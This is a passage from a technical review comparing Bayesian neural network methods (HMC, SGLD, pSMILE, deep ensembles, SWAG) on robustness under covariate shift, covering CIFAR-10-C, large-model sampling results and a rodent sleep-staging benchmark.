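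Izmailov and colleagues make this argument for both methods but tested neither. The dropout ensemble of Balabanov and colleagues scored about five points higher than HMC on CIFAR-10-C, which is consistent with the argument. Results from these methods are not evidence that the exact posterior is robust, because each method avoids the feature of the posterior that hurts performance under covariate shift.

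### Samplers that add noise

SGLD has no such protection, because its noise is equally strong for every weight, including the weights that the data leave free. For a free weight u and step size η, the update is

u ← (1 − η/α²) u + √(2η) ε

where ε is a standard Gaussian draw. If u starts at zero, its variance after t steps is approximately

α² × (1 − exp(−2ηt/α²))

which rises to the prior variance α². At ηt = α²/20 the weight has about 10% of the prior variance, and at ηt = 2α² it has 98%. A short run from a trained network should therefore be nearly as robust as that network, while a long run should develop HMC's weakness.

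This could explain why SGLD beat HMC by nearly eight points on CIFAR-10-C, but only if SGLD's free weights had not yet spread out. One could check by comparing the spread of its first-layer weights along low-variance components with the prior's, as Izmailov and colleagues did for HMC. If the two matched, SGLD's robustness would need another explanation.

### Current samplers and larger models

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is now practical for networks with millions of weights. They write that sampling takes about as long as ordinary training when it starts from a good solution found by that training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times longer. Prediction is still slow, because every stored sample has to process every input. They estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when the work is spread over several processors.

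Their main evidence is a table of results from three earlier papers.

| Network and task | Weights sampled | Score | Sampler | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log-likelihood | −0.26 | −0.30 (deep ensemble) |
| | | Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.90 (deep ensemble) |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Log-likelihood | −0.77 | −0.99 (deep ensemble) |
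| | | Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.77 (deep ensemble) |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log-likelihood | −0.31 | −0.56 (averaged weights) |
| | | Calibration error | 0.005 | 0.014 (averaged weights) |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar text (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.80 (SGD) |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.40 | 4.20 (SGD) |

None of these scores measures accuracy under covariate shift. Six of the eight come from ordinary image tests, and the Llama 3 rows cover detection and the loss on English text. Only the first two networks are compared with a deep ensemble. Paulin and colleagues compare the wide network with a single network whose weights are averaged over late training steps, and Duffield and colleagues compare Llama 3 with ordinary fine-tuning.

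The Llama 3 result resembles the HMC pattern in that HMC was also slightly better than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images. Random weights along free directions could plausibly explain this advantage. But the Llama 3 sampler also had a higher loss. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy per token, a difference of 0.2 means that the sampler's average gave the correct token a typical probability about 18% lower.

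The first two networks come from *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026). Its sampler, pSMILE, moves the weights at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change their direction. The sampler's only noise comes from the random differences between small batches, and it rescales the gradients so that this noise is about equally strong for every weight. Several chains start from separately trained networks, and the prior is a Gaussian with variance 1.

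On CIFAR-10, the typical probability given to the correct label, calculated from the log-likelihood, was 0.77 for pSMILE and 0.74 for the ensemble. An older cyclical sampler did as well as pSMILE, with a log-likelihood of −0.258 against −0.260. On the vision transformer, two of the three samplers were less accurate than the ensemble, although all three had much better log-likelihoods.

These results show half of the HMC pattern in larger networks, where averaging posterior samples also beats an ensemble on ordinary test images. The comparison may also share a limitation of the 2021 benchmark, the lack of data augmentation. ResNet-18 reached 90% accuracy here but usually reaches about 95% with augmentation, which may help ensembles more than samplers.

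It is unclear how closely pSMILE approximates the exact posterior. Sommer and colleagues prove that, in the limit of tiny steps, the method samples correctly if and only if the batch noise is equally strong in all directions. On an elongated ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, the simplest rescaled version had a squared bias of 0.04 to 0.09, compared with 0.0001 for the full-batch sampler. With the same number of passes over the data, its predictions matched the full-batch sampler's on two of three small regression problems. On the third, its log-likelihood was 2.02, compared with 2.20 for the full-batch sampler.

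A sampler of this kind has particular difficulty with free directions, because no training example produces a gradient along them and so there is no batch noise to rescale. The free weights may stay closer to their trained values than they would under the posterior, which would make pSMILE more robust than HMC but less faithful to the posterior. If the weights do spread out to match the prior, the damage could be worse than with HMC, because the prior variance of 1 is five times what HMC used on CIFAR-10. Testing the finished chains on CIFAR-10-C would show which happens.

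Sommer and Rügamer defend the simple Gaussian prior by arguing that networks using it have reached state-of-the-art results. This reply to critics is reasonable for ordinary test data, but it doesn't address the objection about covariate shift.

### Local posteriors around ensemble members

Jordahn and colleagues found that adding local posteriors to large deep ensembles hurt performance on in-distribution data but improved out-of-distribution measures, which seems to be the reverse of the HMC result.

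The out-of-distribution images for their CIFAR-10 networks came from unfamiliar classes, where HMC also had a slight lead, so half of the conflict disappears.

The results on ordinary data differ, possibly because of how the samples are produced. Draws from a crude Gaussian around a trained network fit the data less well than the network does, and they mostly make similar predictions. In a small ensemble, the variety they add may outweigh the poorer fit. A large ensemble already has plenty of variety from its separately trained members, so nothing offsets the poorer fit. This would explain why plain ensembles did better only once they were large enough. With HMC samples, by contrast, averaging more than makes up for the poorer fit on clean images.

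On this reading, the study is better evidence about the local approximations than about the exact posterior. A more direct comparison would measure accuracy on CIFAR-10-C while widening each member's distribution along free directions only. If the free-weight account is right, accuracy should fall as the width approaches the prior's.

### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine approximate methods on recordings of brain and muscle activity in rodents. The task is to label each four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

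The networks trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, and the ordinary test set had 36 more. The shifted test data came from five other groups, with 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and 22 from three outside laboratories, including mutant mice and rats. The outside laboratories used a different type of signal for one of the three input channels.

The two networks, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, had about a million weights each. U-Sleep is fully convolutional, while CNN-GRU combines convolutions with a recurrent layer that tracks the sequence of windows. Each ensemble had ten members. The table gives the macro F1 score and the log-likelihood on the shifted recordings. Macro F1 combines missed windows and false alarms into a score for each sleep stage, then averages over the stages.

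| Method | U-Sleep: F1, ordinary | F1, shifted | Log-likelihood, shifted | CNN-GRU: F1, ordinary | F1, shifted | Log-likelihood, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (single network) | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| SWA (averaged weights) | 91.5 | 78.0 | −0.435 | 91.7 | 77.2 | −0.396 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | −0.376 | 91.8 | 78.8 | −0.361 |
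| Variational, fixed variance | 90.6 | 75.2 | −0.473 | 91.5 | 79.2 | −0.356 |
| Variational, mean-field | 90.5 | 79.6 | −0.415 | 90.8 | 77.4 | −0.390 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | −0.362 | 91.2 | 78.7 | −0.375 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | −0.299 | 91.3 | 79.7 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | −0.315 | 91.9 | 77.7 | −0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | −0.311 | 91.9 | 78.9 | −0.352 |

Averaging helped more on the shifted recordings than on the ordinary ones, and deep ensembles had the best log-likelihood under shift with both networks. Many of the smaller differences are uncertain. The single U-Sleep network's F1 score under shift has a 95% interval of ±4.4 points, and the published intervals for ensembles are probably too narrow because the resampled ensembles share members.

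MultiSWA averages ten SWA solutions, and MultiSWAG adds a Gaussian around each of them, so comparing the two isolates the effect of local spread. Their F1 scores were the same on ordinary recordings, but on shifted ones MultiSWAG scored 0.3 points higher with U-Sleep and 1.2 points higher with CNN-GRU. This fits Jordahn and colleagues' conclusion that local spread can help away from the training data, and extends it to classification. However, the Gaussians come from SWAG, so they are probably narrow along free directions.

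Of the nine methods, SGLD is the closest to HMC. It performed as well as the ensemble on ordinary recordings and worse on shifted ones, but it outperformed the single network on both. It did not show the severe failure seen with HMC.

The reason is probably not that the chains were too short. With the published settings, each SGLD update shrinks a free weight by 0.01% in CNN-GRU and 0.03% in U-Sleep. If the sampler used the same batches as ordinary training, the discarded first third of each chain contained about 45,000 updates. By the formula above, that is enough for the variance of free weights to reach almost exactly its prior value.

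Sørensen and colleagues chose the prior by validation score, which gave standard deviations of about 0.017 for CNN-GRU and 0.010 for U-Sleep, far smaller than the 0.447 used for HMC on CIFAR-10. Free weights this small may do little harm even when they are fully random. Batch normalization weakens this argument because it rescales each channel, so the size of the free weights relative to the others matters more than their absolute size. Repeating the SGLD runs with wider priors would test whether the narrow prior protected them.

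The study does not test the exact posterior. Each SGLD chain began at a trained network, and the researchers do not claim that it converged. The shift is also not purely covariate shift, because laboratories score sleep by different conventions, so the correct label for the same signal may change. Greater accuracy on these recordings is good evidence for ensembles in this application, but weaker evidence about what happens when only the inputs change.

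Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether uncertain predictions identify windows that human scorers had marked as containing artefacts, such as electrical interference. With U-Sleep, the AUC was 0.66 for SGLD, 0.51 for the deep ensemble and 0.44 for the single network. Random free weights would be expected to give SGLD this advantage. SGLD had no advantage with CNN-GRU, where it and the single network both scored 0.54 and the ensemble scored 0.57.
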